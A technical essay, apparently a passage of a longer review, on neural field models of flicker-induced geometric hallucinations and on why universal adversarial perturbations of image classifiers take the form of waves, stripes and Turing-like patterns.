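The factor is 1 for exact alignment, falls to zero at 45 degrees and is negative between 45 and 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, the connections run equally in all directions. Even modes have the advantage only when the factor is negative, and at a given wavelength that advantage is at most about 22 per cent of the one odd modes have under exact alignment. Within this model, the contours in honeycombs and cobwebs are therefore evidence against the strict alignment that the anatomy had suggested.

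Other changes to the model would also produce these contours. Bressloff and colleagues (2002) suggest that the even modes could dominate if the lateral connections are stronger than they had assumed, or if light and dark waves form first and the contours develop from them. A separate circuit around the pinwheel centres, with connections in all directions, could have the same effect. The first two explanations would keep the strict alignment. The hallucinations do not show which explanation is correct.

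## Do experiments support the cortical theory of hallucinations?

Most tests of the cortical theory use flickering light rather than drugs, because the experimenter can choose the light's rate, brightness and position and stop it immediately. *A Model for the Origin and Properties of Flicker-Induced Geometric Phosphenes* (Rule, Stoffregen and Ermentrout, 2011) adapts the theory to flicker and derives which patterns people should see at which flicker rates.

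### How flicker could destabilize the cortex

Rule and colleagues model V1 as a sheet of excitatory and inhibitory neurons in which inhibition reaches further than excitation. Without flicker, the uniform state is stable. A disturbance makes activity oscillate at about 13 Hz (cycles per second), but the oscillations die away. Each flash delivers the same input to every excitatory neuron. Flashes at a suitable rate amplify the oscillations, just as pushing a swing at the right moments makes it go higher.

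Because the uniform activity now rises and falls with the light, its stability depends on what happens over a whole flicker cycle. The connections are shift-invariant, so the modes are again waves. For each wave, Rule and colleagues calculate the factors by which one flicker cycle multiplies a tiny ripple. (There are two factors for each wave, because the model has two populations.) A ripple grows if one of its factors is above 1 or below −1, and these two cases give two resonances:

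- **Slow flicker**, at roughly 8 to 12 Hz, pushes a factor above 1. The pattern repeats with every flash and usually consists of hexagons.
- **Faster flicker**, at roughly 17 to 25 Hz, pushes a factor below −1. Each flash reverses the pattern, so that active and inactive regions change places, and the pattern usually consists of stripes. At 18 Hz, it repeats about nine times a second.

The reversal helps to explain why the shapes differ. Hexagons combine three waves at 60 degrees to one another. If their amplitudes are A, B and C, the growth of the first follows an equation of the form

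dA/dt = A(L − gA² − hB² − hC²) + cBC,

and the other two follow matching equations. L, g and h have the same meanings as in the drug model. The last term lets any two waves reinforce the third, which favours hexagons. Under fast flicker, waiting for one flash changes the sign of all three amplitudes, and the equation must still hold afterwards. Every term changes sign except cBC, so c must be zero. Stripes can then win, depending on g and h, and Rule and colleagues never managed to stabilize hexagons at these rates. Slow flicker imposes no such condition, and hexagons appear first.

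Earlier observations only partly fit these predictions. In a 2006 study by Becker and Elliott, people reported honeycombs, zigzags and rectangles at 10 Hz, and spirals, radial patterns and lines at 20 to 30 Hz, although most types appeared over a broad range. In 1973, Remole measured the dimmest flicker at which each of three people saw patterns. One was most sensitive near 10 and 24 Hz, which resembles the two resonances, but the other two had a single peak in sensitivity near 20 Hz. *Stroboscopically induced visual hallucinations*, the 2025 review, cites a less favourable result. Shevelev and colleagues matched the flicker to each person's alpha rhythm, a brain oscillation at 8 to 12 Hz, and radial patterns became more common than at rates 1 Hz higher or lower, but the model produces mainly hexagons in that range.

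Even clear evidence of both resonances would reveal little about the wiring across the sheet. When Rule and colleagues replaced the sheet with just two pairs of excitatory and inhibitory units, the dynamics were qualitatively similar. At some flicker rates the two pairs took turns being active, and at slower rates one pair suppressed the other.

### Flicker confined to a ring

Full-field hallucinations change constantly and are hard to measure. In *Sensory dynamics of visual hallucinations in the normal population*, Pearson, Chiou and colleagues (2016) simplified them by flickering only a thin white ring on a black background. People saw light grey blobs moving around the ring, first in one direction and then in the other. Participants judged how strong the blobs looked by comparing them with real blobs of known contrast in a smaller ring. In two groups, of 28 and 24 people, the apparent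 contrast peaked when the ring flickered at about 11 Hz.

Another experiment, with 20 people, tested whether the blobs could come entirely from the retina. Each eye saw its own ring, flickering at 2.5 Hz. When the two rings flashed alternately, a neuron with input from both eyes would receive flashes at 5 Hz, closer to the 11 Hz peak. The blobs looked stronger then than when the rings flashed together. At 21 Hz, where alternation moves the combined rate further from the peak, they looked weaker. At each frequency, alternating the rings didn't change the flicker rate in either eye, so the difference must arise where signals from the two eyes combine, which is in the cortex.

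Pearson and colleagues also cut gaps in the ring. People saw rotation for less time when there were more gaps or the gaps were wider. This suggests that activity spreads between neighbouring parts of the cortex, but only four people took part in each version.

To explain the blobs, Pearson and colleagues applied the flicker model to a ring of cortex. It produced a *standing wave*, a pattern that stays in place while its peaks and troughs alternate. A standing wave is the sum of two equal waves moving in opposite directions:

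2 cos(kx) cos(ωt) = cos(kx − ωt) + cos(kx + ωt)

Here k sets the spacing and ω the speed of the alternation. Motion detectors for the two directions respond equally to such a pattern. In the model, these detectors feed two competing populations, so the perceived direction switches from time to time. Nine observers did report the two directions about equally often. But the rotation comes from this second stage, so what people see is not a direct picture of the modelled activity in V1.

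The 11 Hz peak provides limited support for the theory because Pearson and colleagues set their model's natural frequency to 5.5 Hz so that its fast resonance, at twice that frequency, would match the data. The earlier model had a natural frequency of 13 Hz and responded to flicker near 10 Hz through its slow resonance, so either resonance can fit the same observation. The ring model also produced standing waves only between 8 and 18 Hz, whereas people saw blobs at every rate tested, from 2.5 to about 30 Hz.

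The waves in the ring model are about 9 mm long, roughly three times the 2.4 to 3.2 mm that Bressloff and colleagues inferred from full-field hallucinations. The wavelength is also adjustable rather than an independent prediction, because in both models it scales with the assumed range of the connections.

### Rhythm and rate

If resonance causes the patterns, irregular flashes should work less well than regular ones, even when the amount of light is the same. Amaya, Behrens and colleagues tested this on 20 people in *Effect of frequency and rhythmicity on flicker light-induced hallucinatory phenomena* (2023). They used average rates of 3, 8, 10 and 18 flashes a second, with one regular and two irregular versions of each, and always kept the light on for 30 per cent of the time. After each two-minute period, participants rated what they had seen. Regular flicker at 10 flashes a second produced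 the most intense geometric patterns and motion, and irregular flicker at the same average rate greatly reduced both.

This is good evidence that timing matters, and it counts against explanations based only on the amount of light. It doesn't specifically support Rule and colleagues' model, because any system with a natural rhythm could behave this way.

The 2025 review objects that the model predicts two separate ranges of effective flicker rates, whereas experiments generally find one. Testing only four widely spaced rates can't settle this, because it would miss a gap between 10 and 18 Hz. Averaging over people could also hide a gap if their natural frequencies differ. A better test would try many closely spaced rates on each person and analyse each person's results separately.

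Simple hallucinations can also occur without flicker, however. *Visual hallucinations induced by Ganzflicker and Ganzfeld differ in frequency* (Shenyan, Lisi and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 minutes of 10 Hz flicker with 25 minutes of uniform, unchanging light in 30 people. Flicker produced simple hallucinations, such as colours, shapes and patterns, more often, but the unchanging light produced them too. People who hallucinated often in one condition tended to do so in the other. Shenyan and colleagues suggest that hallucinations in both conditions depend on the excitability of the visual cortex, which flicker may amplify. Constant light provides no rhythm for the flicker model to resonate with, so the model needs some other source of instability or noise to explain these cases.

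### Real patterns that induce illusory ones

*Reproducibility via Neural Fields of Visual Illusions Induced by Localized Stimuli* (Tamekue, Prandi and Chitour, 2024) describes experiments in which Billock and Tsou (2007) combined flicker with real patterns. When people looked at a disc of rays with a blank, flickering surround, they saw rings in the surround. When the disc contained rings, they saw rotating rays. Swapping the centre and surround gave corresponding results. Rays and rings correspond to perpendicular stripes in V1, so the illusory stripes ran at right angles to the real ones. One would expect parallel stripes if the real pattern had merely given one of several unstable waves a head start.

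Tamekue and colleagues model the case with real rays, using a neural field with Mexican-hat connections. They prove that if each neuron's output is proportional to its activity, the blank region contains a mixture of both stripe directions, which is not what people see. An output that levels off equally for positive and negative activity fails too. With a suitable imbalance between the two limits, their simulations produce the perpendicular stripes. The input in these simulations is constant, and Tamekue and colleagues suggest that flicker causes only the illusory motion. If they are right, this half of the experiment supports lateral interactions and a particular kind of saturation, but not resonance.

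In a related illusion, the MacKay effect, first described in 1957, a dense pattern of black and white rays makes people see faint rings, without any flicker. *A Mathematical Model of the Visual MacKay Effect* (Tamekue, Prandi and Chitour, 2023) reproduces this with a linear model whose excitability is below the threshold at which patterns form by themselves.

A perfect set of rays looks the same at any magnification, so its stripes in V1 don't change when they shift along x. By Curie's principle, a stable network with the same symmetry can't turn them into rings, which do change with magnification, so the linear model must include something that breaks the symmetry. Real drawings of rays break it because they have a crowded centre, where black and white alternate very quickly. Tamekue and colleagues represent this centre by adding a small disc to the input, and the rings develop from it.

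The reverse illusion, in which real rings produce rays, is more informative. Rings with a blank surround look the same after any rotation about the centre, so nothing in the stimulus favours one set of rays over a rotated copy. A stable network with rotational symmetry could respond only with rings. Seeing rays therefore requires either an instability or some asymmetry in the visual system. Tamekue and colleagues (2023) obtained rays by adding two faint ones to the input, which assumes the asymmetry instead of explaining it.

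An instability like the one Ermentrout and Cowan proposed could produce the rays. But V1 is not perfectly symmetric under these rotations, because each hemisphere represents only half of the visual field and the sheet of cortex ends at its borders. The psychophysical results can't rule out an effect of those borders.

### Standing waves in the mouse

Borders are central to the most direct test so far, which imaged cortical activity during flicker. In *Spatiotemporal resonance in mouse primary visual cortex*, Gulbinaite, Nazari and colleagues (2024) used mice because a mouse's smooth cortex lets a camera record a large area at once. The mice were awake and carried a fluorescent sensor for glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to excite one another.

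The accompanying dataset, *iGluSnFR wide-field imaging responses to 2-72 Hz flicker* (2024), describes a camera that took 150 images a second of an area 8.6 mm across, with each pixel covering 0.067 mm. A disc of light 35 degrees wide, on the mouse's left, varied smoothly in brightness. Each mouse saw 30 flicker rates between 2 and 72 Hz, each shown ten times for ten seconds.

V1 responded most strongly to flicker near 8, 15 and 33 Hz. People show similar peaks near 10, 15 to 20, and 40 to 50 Hz. At every flicker rate, activity rose in the part of V1 that represents the disc's position, and at some rates it also peaked elsewhere. Gulbinaite and colleagues found that these patterns behaved as standing waves and matched solutions of a linear wave equation confined to the visual cortex.

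In one dimension, the wave equation is

∂²u/∂t² = v² ∂²u/∂x²,

where u is the activity and v is the speed at which a disturbance travels. Suppose the waves are confined to a strip of length ℓ and reflect from its ends. A standing wave must then fit a whole number n of half-wavelengths into the strip, which allows only the frequencies

f = nv/(2ℓ).

The wavelength is v/f, so doubling the frequency halves the spacing. In the mice, the patterns did become finer as the flicker rate rose. In Advanced Science News' *How flickering lights cause hallucinations in our brains* (2024), Gulbinaite described "an invisible boundary" that keeps the waves inside the visual cortex.

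This explanation requires only that disturbances travel at a finite speed and reflect at a border, without lateral inhibition or an instability. The resulting pattern would carry information about that speed and about the size and shape of the visual area, but much less about the balance of excitation and inhibition. The response peaks at 8 and 15 Hz don't distinguish the two theories either, because they fit both a natural frequency and its double, as in the model of Rule and colleagues, and the first two standing waves of a strip.

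The stimulus also limits the comparison with human hallucinations. People see the patterns best when flicker fills the whole visual field evenly, but the mice saw a disc on one side. The disc itself breaks the symmetry, so the response could be uneven without any instability.

Some of the signal might also come from outside the cortex. *Cell-type-specific propagation of visual flicker* (Schneider, Tzanou and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings from mice in which neurons in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye, followed flicker closely up to 40 Hz, while neurons in V1 followed it much more weakly. A glutamate sensor could register signals arriving from the thalamus as well as the cortex's own activity. These signals might contribute to the 33 Hz peak, but they are less likely to explain activity far from the disc's position in V1.

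Advanced Science News presented the study as experimental proof that standing waves cause the hallucinations. Gulbinaite was more cautious in a statement published by Medical Xpress (2024): "We don't have a definitive answer yet". Nobody knows whether the mice saw geometric patterns.

### Standing waves and Turing patterns

Two accounts appear to contradict each other on whether these results support the theory. According to Gulbinaite and colleagues, mathematical models explain flicker hallucinations as standing waves, and their experiment supplied the missing evidence. The 2025 review argues that the same experiment is evidence against the models because they predict Turing patterns, not standing waves.

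Gulbinaite and colleagues are right about the wording. Rule and colleagues call their fast-flicker stripes a standing wave, and Pearson and colleagues use the same term for their ring. (Michael Rule is also an author of the mouse study.) The stripes in the flicker model are also a Turing pattern. The two terms are compatible because "standing wave" describes how a pattern behaves in time, while "Turing pattern" describes how it arises, through an instability that selects a spacing.

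The review is nevertheless right that the mouse patterns differ from those in the model. A standing wave can come from an instability in the sheet or from reflections at its borders, and the two origins have different consequences:

| | Fast-flicker stripes in the 2011 model | Linear waves in a bounded area |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the spacing | Ranges of excitation and inhibition, and flicker rate | Wave speed and flicker rate |
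| Effect of faster flicker | Coarser pattern | Finer pattern |
| Frequency of the activity | Half the flicker rate | The flicker rate |
| Effect of dimming the light | Pattern disappears below a threshold | Pattern weakens in proportion |
| Position of the peaks | Can vary between trials | The same on every trial |

The last three rows offer the cleanest tests because they don't depend on measuring the spacing. They also affect how recordings should be analysed, since averaging many trials, or extracting only the activity at the flicker rate, would preserve a border-related pattern but remove much of the pattern the model predicts.

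The review's main objection to the model concerns the relation between flicker rate and pattern size, and the mouse data do conflict with the model on this point. The human evidence is limited. Gulbinaite states that people report finer patterns at higher rates, and Smythies published similar observations in 1959 and 1960. When he doubled the flicker rate during stimulation, the pattern seemed to become twice as fine, as v/f predicts. Rule and colleagues noted that nobody had replicated his result. According to the review, researchers have not studied the relation systematically, partly because they lack a good way to measure the spacing of a hallucination.

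Smythies's observation is not a strict test of the model. The prediction of coarser patterns applies separately within the slow and fast ranges, and doubling the rate from 9 to 18 Hz crosses from one range to the other. A stricter test would compare two rates within the same range, such as 18 and 22 Hz, in the same person.

### Patterns and brain areas that the models leave out

The review also argues that neural field models omit much of what people see, including chequerboards, lattices, honeycombs, kaleidoscopic and fractal-like forms, visual noise and colour. This objection is too strong for some of these patterns. Ermentrout and Cowan derived hexagons and squares, Bressloff and colleagues derived lattices made of contours, and the flicker model produces hexagons at low flicker rates.

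The objection is stronger for patterns that are not centred on the point of gaze. Because of the logarithmic map, any regular pattern in V1 should appear finest at the centre and grow towards the edge. Yet some people report grids and lattices that repeat evenly across the visual field. An evenly spaced grid would require V1 activity with irregularities that exactly cancel the map's distortion, and nothing in the models would cause that. Later visual areas may be involved, or the reports may be rough descriptions of patterns whose size does vary.

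Functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow and oxygen that accompany neural activity, raises a different difficulty. The review reports that in studies comparing regular with irregular flashes, regular flashes increased activity in higher visual areas that respond to shape and motion, and strengthened the coupling between those areas and the thalamus. Activity in early visual areas, including V1, did not change. An earlier fMRI study by ffytche also found no increase in V1 activity during flicker.

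Rule and colleagues reply that a pattern makes some regions more active and others less, so the average doesn't rise. The stripes may also be too fine for a scanner to resolve, and because they reverse with every flash, averaging over time would erase them. Higher areas could respond strongly because they contain cells tuned to the shapes that V1 produces. Dolcini (2025), in *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences*, similarly considers the weak V1 signal compatible with hallucinations that start in V1 and spread.

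This reply is reasonable, but it means that the existing scans can neither support nor refute a source in V1. Slow flicker might allow a better test. The hexagons in the model return to the same places with every flash, so averaging over time would not cancel them, and a sharp enough scan could detect them if they stayed still. Rule and colleagues suggest that a small real pattern at the centre of gaze, like those Billock and Tsou used, could hold the hallucination steady during the scan.

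## Why do universal adversarial perturbations look like waves and stripes?

A theory linking patterns to connections is much easier to check in an artificial network, where every weight is available, than in a person's visual cortex, where nobody can read off the connections and compare them with a hallucination. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single faint pattern can change an image classifier's answer on most photographs, and that a pattern computed for one network often works on others. Many such patterns consist of ripples, stripes or regularly spaced spots.

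### The most sensitive direction of linear convolutions

Suppose we add a faint pattern to an image and measure how much a layer's output changes. The layer's sensitivity to the pattern is the size of the output change divided by the size of the pattern, where size means the square root of the sum of squares. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that for any stack of linear convolutional layers with wrap-around edges, a single wave achieves the greatest possible sensitivity.

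The proof builds on the fact that waves are the modes of shift-invariant connections. Write the perturbation as a sum of waves, and let a_k be the amplitude of wave k. The layers multiply that wave by some gain g_k without turning it into any other wave. Different waves are orthogonal, so their squared sizes simply add:

(size of the perturbation)² = Σ |a_k|²
(size of the output change)² = Σ |g_k|² |a_k|²

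If the total in the first line is fixed, the second line is largest when all the amplitude is in the wave with the largest gain. Adding another layer multiplies each gain by another number, so the argument works at any depth. If the image has several colour channels, the best perturbation is one wave in a particular mix of colours. The result also covers skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and batch normalization, which in a trained network only rescales and offsets each channel.

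In the eight-unit ring, the two-cycle wave has a gain of 2, and no other wave has a gain above 1.71. The two-cycle wave is therefore the most sensitive direction even for a single pass through the weights, and repeated passes are only a way to find it.

Many convolutional layers skip positions. A layer with a stride of 2 computes its output only at every second position, which makes some waves indistinguishable. In the ring, the one-cycle and three-cycle waves both have the values 1, 0, −1, 0 at every second unit. Tsuzuku and Sato show that the most sensitive direction is then a combination of the waves that coincide in this way, with at most s² waves for a stride of s horizontally and vertically. Average pooling, which replaces each block of values with its mean, has the same effect. The proof does not cover max-pooling, a nonlinear operation that keeps only the largest value in each block.

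The proof also doesn't cover ordinary non-linear units. Replacing negative values with zero at every position still commutes with shifts, but it adds waves at multiples of the original frequency, so the waves no longer stay separate. Disturbing a hidden layer also may not change the network's answer, because that depends on how the later layers use the disturbance. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether waves change the answer.

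### Waves, noise and single pixels

Tsuzuku and Sato added one wave at a time to a batch of images and measured the fooling rate, the proportion of the network's answers that changed. They tested every frequency on five datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small colour photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The largest change to any pixel was 30/255 of the brightness range for the first three datasets and 10/255 for the CIFAR sets. The table below covers four convolutional networks. Each cell gives the fooling rate of random noise, then that of the most effective wave, in per cent.

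| | LeNet | WideResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 → 0.4 | 55.8 → 90.2 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.4 → 12.5 | 11.4 → 48.1 | 8.3 → 83.7 | 12.6 → 56.9 |
| SVHN | 3.1 → 64.9 | 5.2 → 90.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 4.6 → 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0 → 63.3 | 8.1 → 82.3 | 6.8 → 72.2 | 5.4 → 50.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0 → 83.4 | 26.4 → 93.7 | 25.9 → 95.8 | 22.5 → 72.3 |

Tsuzuku and Sato tested the same wave on four networks using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With pixel changes of at most 10/255, the wave changed 35 to 50 per cent of the networks' answers, while noise changed 8 to 12 per cent. They also tried perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already computed, mostly for other networks. The most effective of these for each network changed 46 to 65 per cent of the answers.

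The comparison with noise favours the waves somewhat, because Tsuzuku and Sato searched for the best wave but not for the best noise. But hundreds of waves were effective in the tests on small images, so the effect doesn't depend on a few lucky frequencies. On ImageNet, even noise of twice the strength changed fewer than 20 per cent of the answers.

Changing a single pixel by the full brightness range had almost no effect on any network. For the CIFAR images, this is a fair comparison with the waves because the total squared sizes are similar. A wave with a peak of 10/255 has a total of about 0.8 in each colour channel of a 32 × 32 image, and a single pixel can contribute at most 1. For ImageNet, the waves in this test had a peak of 20/255 and a total squared size about 150 times the pixel's, so the pixel may have had little effect only because the change was so much smaller.

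MNIST is an exception, since three of the four networks hardly reacted to any wave. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that the digits are so uniform that networks can pick out the true signal. They think LeNet and DenseNet are relatively robust because max-pooling mixes the waves, but VGG networks also use max-pooling and were among the most easily fooled.

These experiments show that waves can act as universal perturbations, but not that universal perturbations must be waves. Tsuzuku and Sato therefore examined the patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed for six networks with an algorithm that does not involve waves. Most of the patterns' energy lay at the low and middle frequencies to which the ImageNet networks were sensitive, unlike the energy of random noise or photographs. They made this comparison by eye, but it connects the optimized patterns with the theory.

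The effective frequencies also came in broad clusters because the filters are small. The ring's connections reach only two places, so its growth rate is a sum of only three terms and can't change abruptly from one frequency to the next. The same is true of a filter three pixels wide. When Tsuzuku and Sato trained such filters to respond to one particular wave on a 32 × 32 image, the filters also responded strongly to waves of similar frequency.

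### Networks without shared filters

The dataset alone can't explain why convolutional networks are sensitive to waves of certain frequencies. If the only cause were that photographs contain useful information at those frequencies, any network trained on them would learn the same sensitivity. Tsuzuku and Sato tested this with a fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before, with separate weights. It had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and they trained it on the same small-image datasets. In most cases it had no sensitive frequencies like those of the convolutional networks.

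But a fully connected network lacks both the local connections of a convolutional one and its sharing of weights between positions. To separate the effects of these two differences, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, trained *locally connected* networks, which have small filters but a different one at each position. They also trained convolutional networks with filters as large as the image. For each network, they computed perturbations of individual images and found the frequency below which half of the perturbation's energy lay.

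Convolutional networks with small filters produced the highest-frequency perturbations. Locally connected networks with filters of the same size produced markedly different perturbations, and convolutional networks with large filters produced lower-frequency ones, so neither locality nor weight sharing alone was responsible for the high frequencies. The contrast between architectures was different for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain little useful fine detail, so it depended partly on the data.

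Caro and colleagues explain the role of filter size with the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis. Under this principle, a pattern confined to a small region must contain a wide range of frequencies, so a small filter can't respond to low frequencies alone. They prove that in linear networks, shrinking the filters shifts the learned features towards high frequencies.

The same preference appeared when they trained linear networks on CIFAR-10 images with a faint signal hidden in each one. The signal differed between classes and was confined to one band of frequencies. Without it, the networks classified 40 to 43 per cent of images correctly. With a high-frequency signal, a three-layer network with small shared filters reached 98 per cent, a locally connected one 55 per cent, and one with image-sized filters 41 per cent. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency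 Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, describes linear networks of this type as ending in a fully connected layer, which would in principle let them all represent the same classifiers. The architecture affected which of those classifiers training found.

Caro and colleagues emphasize high frequencies, whereas Tsuzuku and Sato found that ImageNet networks were most sensitive to low and middle ones and called the link between adversarial perturbations and high frequencies a myth. However, Caro and colleagues compared the spectra of perturbations fitted to individual images, while Tsuzuku and Sato compared the effect of the same wave on many images. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) agrees with Tsuzuku and Sato about universal perturbations. Those restricted to middle frequencies, which often contained spirals, fooled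 networks much more often than those restricted to low or high ones.

### The pattern that most disturbs a layer

The theorem about single waves applies to linear layers. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) uses a linear approximation for real layers. Adding a small perturbation ε to an image x changes a layer's output by about J(x)ε, where the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each pixel. Khrulkov and Oseledets look for one ε that makes this change as large as possible over a batch of images, with a limit on how much any pixel may change. Mathematicians call the solution a singular vector.

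Their method repeats one operation, much like the repeated multiplication in the ring. It passes the pattern forward through J, amplifies the strongest responses, and passes the result back through the transpose of J, which converts responses in the layer into changes to pixels. It then sets each pixel to plus or minus the limit, depending on the sign of that pixel's value. This last step helps explain why the patterns have hard edges instead of a wave's smooth profile.

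Patterns computed from only 64 images, with pixel changes limited to 10/255, changed VGG-19's answers on 60 per cent of 50,000 photographs, VGG-16's on 52 per cent and ResNet50's on 44 per cent. Patterns computed from layers near the input tended to be the most effective. The VGG-19 pattern changed 47 per cent of ResNet50's answers, more than the pattern computed from ResNet50 did, so a pattern's success against a network is poor evidence that it came from that network. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that all these networks learn to detect edges and that the patterns disrupt the networks by adding false edges.

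### The Turing-pattern argument

Some of these images look strikingly like the spots and stripes of animal skins. Tursynbek, Vilkoviskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Turing Patterns from Cellular Automata*, argue that the resemblance comes from the mathematics. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule. In an automaton that D. A. Young published in 1984 as a model of skin patterns, each cell adds up the values around it, with positive weights inside a small radius and negative weights in a ring outside it. The weights sum to zero. If we write the two possible values of a cell as 1 and −1, the new value is the sign of this sum:

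new pattern = sign(Y ⋆ old pattern),

where Y is the set of weights and ⋆ stands for convolution. In its simplest version, which leaves out the extra amplification of strong responses, the method of Khrulkov and Oseledets follows the rule

new pattern = sign(JᵀJ × old pattern),

with JᵀJ added up over the batch. The two rules have the same form if JᵀJ acts as a convolution.

For a single image it usually doesn't. In a stack of convolutional layers whose units replace negative values with zero, the Jacobian is a product such as

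J = D₂M₂D₁M₁.

The matrices M₁ and M₂ contain the filters and are shift-invariant. D₁ and D₂ are diagonal and record which units are active, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. These depend on the image, because a filter may respond to a dog's ear but not to the sky beside it. Tursynbek and colleagues therefore average over many images and assume that:

1. every unit in a layer is active on about the same fraction of images;
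2. the on–off states of different layers are independent;
3. the covariance between the on–off states of two units in the same layer depends only on their relative position.

For the first layer, assumption 1 is enough. If each unit is active on a fraction c of the images, the average of JᵀJ is c M₁ᵀM₁, which is a convolution apart from effects at the image's border. For deeper layers, the calculation starts at the deepest layer and works outwards. At each stage a matrix A, already a convolution on average, has a diagonal matrix D on either side. The entry of DAD that links units l and m averages to

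(average of A_lm) × (average of D_l D_m).

Assumption 2 allows the average to split into these two factors. The first depends only on the relative position of l and m, and so does the second, by assumptions 1 and 3. Their product is therefore another convolution. The derivation leaves out pooling and skip connections. Tursynbek and colleagues estimate the border error at about 0.5 per cent for filters up to 10 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, but the ratio 10/224 is about 4.5 per cent, which is still small.

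They tested the first two assumptions on VGG-19. In the first six layers, the standard deviation of the active fraction was between 8 and 17 per cent of its mean, so assumption 1 holds roughly. For assumption 2, they measured how often corresponding units in successive layers were in the same state and compared the result with 50 per cent. A better benchmark is how often the units would match if they were independent, which depends on how often the units in each layer are active. Units in the first layer are active 65 per cent of the time and those in the second 43 per cent, so independent units would match 48 per cent of the time, which is also the measured rate. Independence implies 53 per cent for the third and fourth layers, where the measured rate was 52, and 55 per cent for the fifth and sixth, where the measured rate was also 55. The data thus support the assumption better than the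 comparison with 50 per cent suggests, although averages over a whole layer could hide strong dependence between particular units.

Tursynbek and colleagues justify assumption 3 by arguing that no position is special in a large enough batch of images. This can only be approximately true of photographs, which tend to have the sky at the top and the main object near the centre.

Replacing the photographs with blank white images is a more direct test, and it gave nearly the same pattern and fooling rate. On a blank image, all units that share a filter are in the same state, except near the border. The matrices D then commute with shifts, so JᵀJ is a convolution without needing any of the three assumptions. The agreement between the two batches suggests that the variety in photographs does average out. The pattern still depends on data, because the network learned its filters from photographs.

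From this argument, Tursynbek and colleagues also expected deeper layers to produce coarser patterns, because they involve more convolutions. They computed patterns for each of the first 15 layers of VGG-19, and the typical feature size grew with depth. Part of this growth probably comes from pooling, which the derivation omits. Each pooling layer in VGG-19 halves the resolution, so a filter after it covers twice as many pixels of the original image in each direction. A coarse pattern may therefore indicate many layers, strong pooling or large filters.

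The proof's assumptions establish that the connections are symmetric, but not that they have the Mexican-hat shape of Young's automaton, with positive weights nearby and negative ones further away. A convolution need not have this shape. If the averaged JᵀJ amplified uniform brightness most, the result would be a flat patch of colour. The Mexican-hat shape has to come from the trained filters.

Tursynbek and colleagues also ran the automaton on its own and added its output to photographs. Patterns made with random settings changed 53 per cent of VGG-19's and MobileNetV2's answers and 45 per cent of InceptionV3's. Such patterns can't contain information about any particular network, yet they work on all three networks. Adjusting the automaton to each network raised the rates to up to 95 per cent for MobileNetV2, 80 per cent for VGG-19 and 54 per cent for InceptionV3.

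Most of the adjusted patterns they analysed were nearly single waves, since keeping only their strongest frequencies hardly changed their appearance or effect. Some of the patterns for InceptionV3 were exceptions. Other building blocks may be more effective than waves. *Frame the adversary* (2026) builds perturbations from other families of patterns, whose members are not orthogonal to one another, and reports that these perturbations fool networks more often and transfer better between them. It is not yet known how these families relate to the frequency preferences that different architectures share.

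### What takes the place of lateral connections

An image classifier has no connections between pixels or between units in the same convolutional layer. But the matrix JᵀJ effectively connects two pixels if some unit in the chosen layer responds to both, so they influence each other in the iteration.

Take a one-dimensional edge filter with the weights −1, −1, 1, 1. Applying it forwards and then backwards gives each pixel a weight of 4 on itself, 1 on its nearest neighbours, −2 on pixels two places away and −1 on pixels three places away. These weights are positive at short range, negative at longer range, and sum to zero, as Young's automaton requires. A wave that advances by an angle t from one pixel to the next has the gain

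4 + 2 cos t − 4 cos 2t − 2 cos 3t,

which is largest for a wavelength of about 5.1 pixels. Edge detection thus supplies the Mexican hat that the linear argument needs. The reversed filter 1, 1, −1, −1 produces exactly the same weights, so the pattern can't reveal which side of an edge the filter prefers to be bright.

The sign rule makes the spacing less precise than this gain suggests. With these weights, stripes that repeat every four, five or six pixels all stay the same from one step to the next, so the starting noise helps determine which spacing appears.

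The correspondence with the cortical theory is close, but not complete:

| Cortical theory | Singular-vector method |
|---|---|
| Lateral connections between neurons | Filters applied forwards, then backwards |
| Feedback within the cortex | Steps repeated by the algorithm |
| Neural output levels off | Each pixel has a fixed limit |
| Pattern forms above a threshold of excitability | No threshold |
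| Logarithmic map turns stripes into rings, rays or spirals | Stripes appear directly in the image |

In the cortical model, a pattern is evidence that the uniform state has become unstable. The algorithm has no such threshold. It sets every pixel to its limit at each step, so it produces a pattern however weakly the network responds, and that pattern alone is not evidence of an instability in the network.

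Shift symmetry also implies that moving a universal perturbation should not destroy its effect. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) tested this by shifting perturbations designed to make networks classify images as a particular class, such as "bird". Any part that left one side of the image was wrapped round to the other. Perturbations made for individual images did no better than chance once the shift exceeded eight pixels. Universal perturbations kept some but not all of their effect, so the symmetry is only approximate in practice.

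### Patch grids in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and multiplies each patch by the same matrix before the attention layers. This first step is a convolution whose stride equals its filter width. It is symmetric only under shifts by whole patches, so by Tsuzuku and Sato's result on strides, its most sensitive direction can combine up to 16², or 256, waves. These are enough to form any pattern within a patch. The pattern repeats in every patch, though its strength and sign may vary across the image as a wave. The theory therefore predicts a grid with the same spacing as the patches, and the trained weights determine the pattern in each cell.

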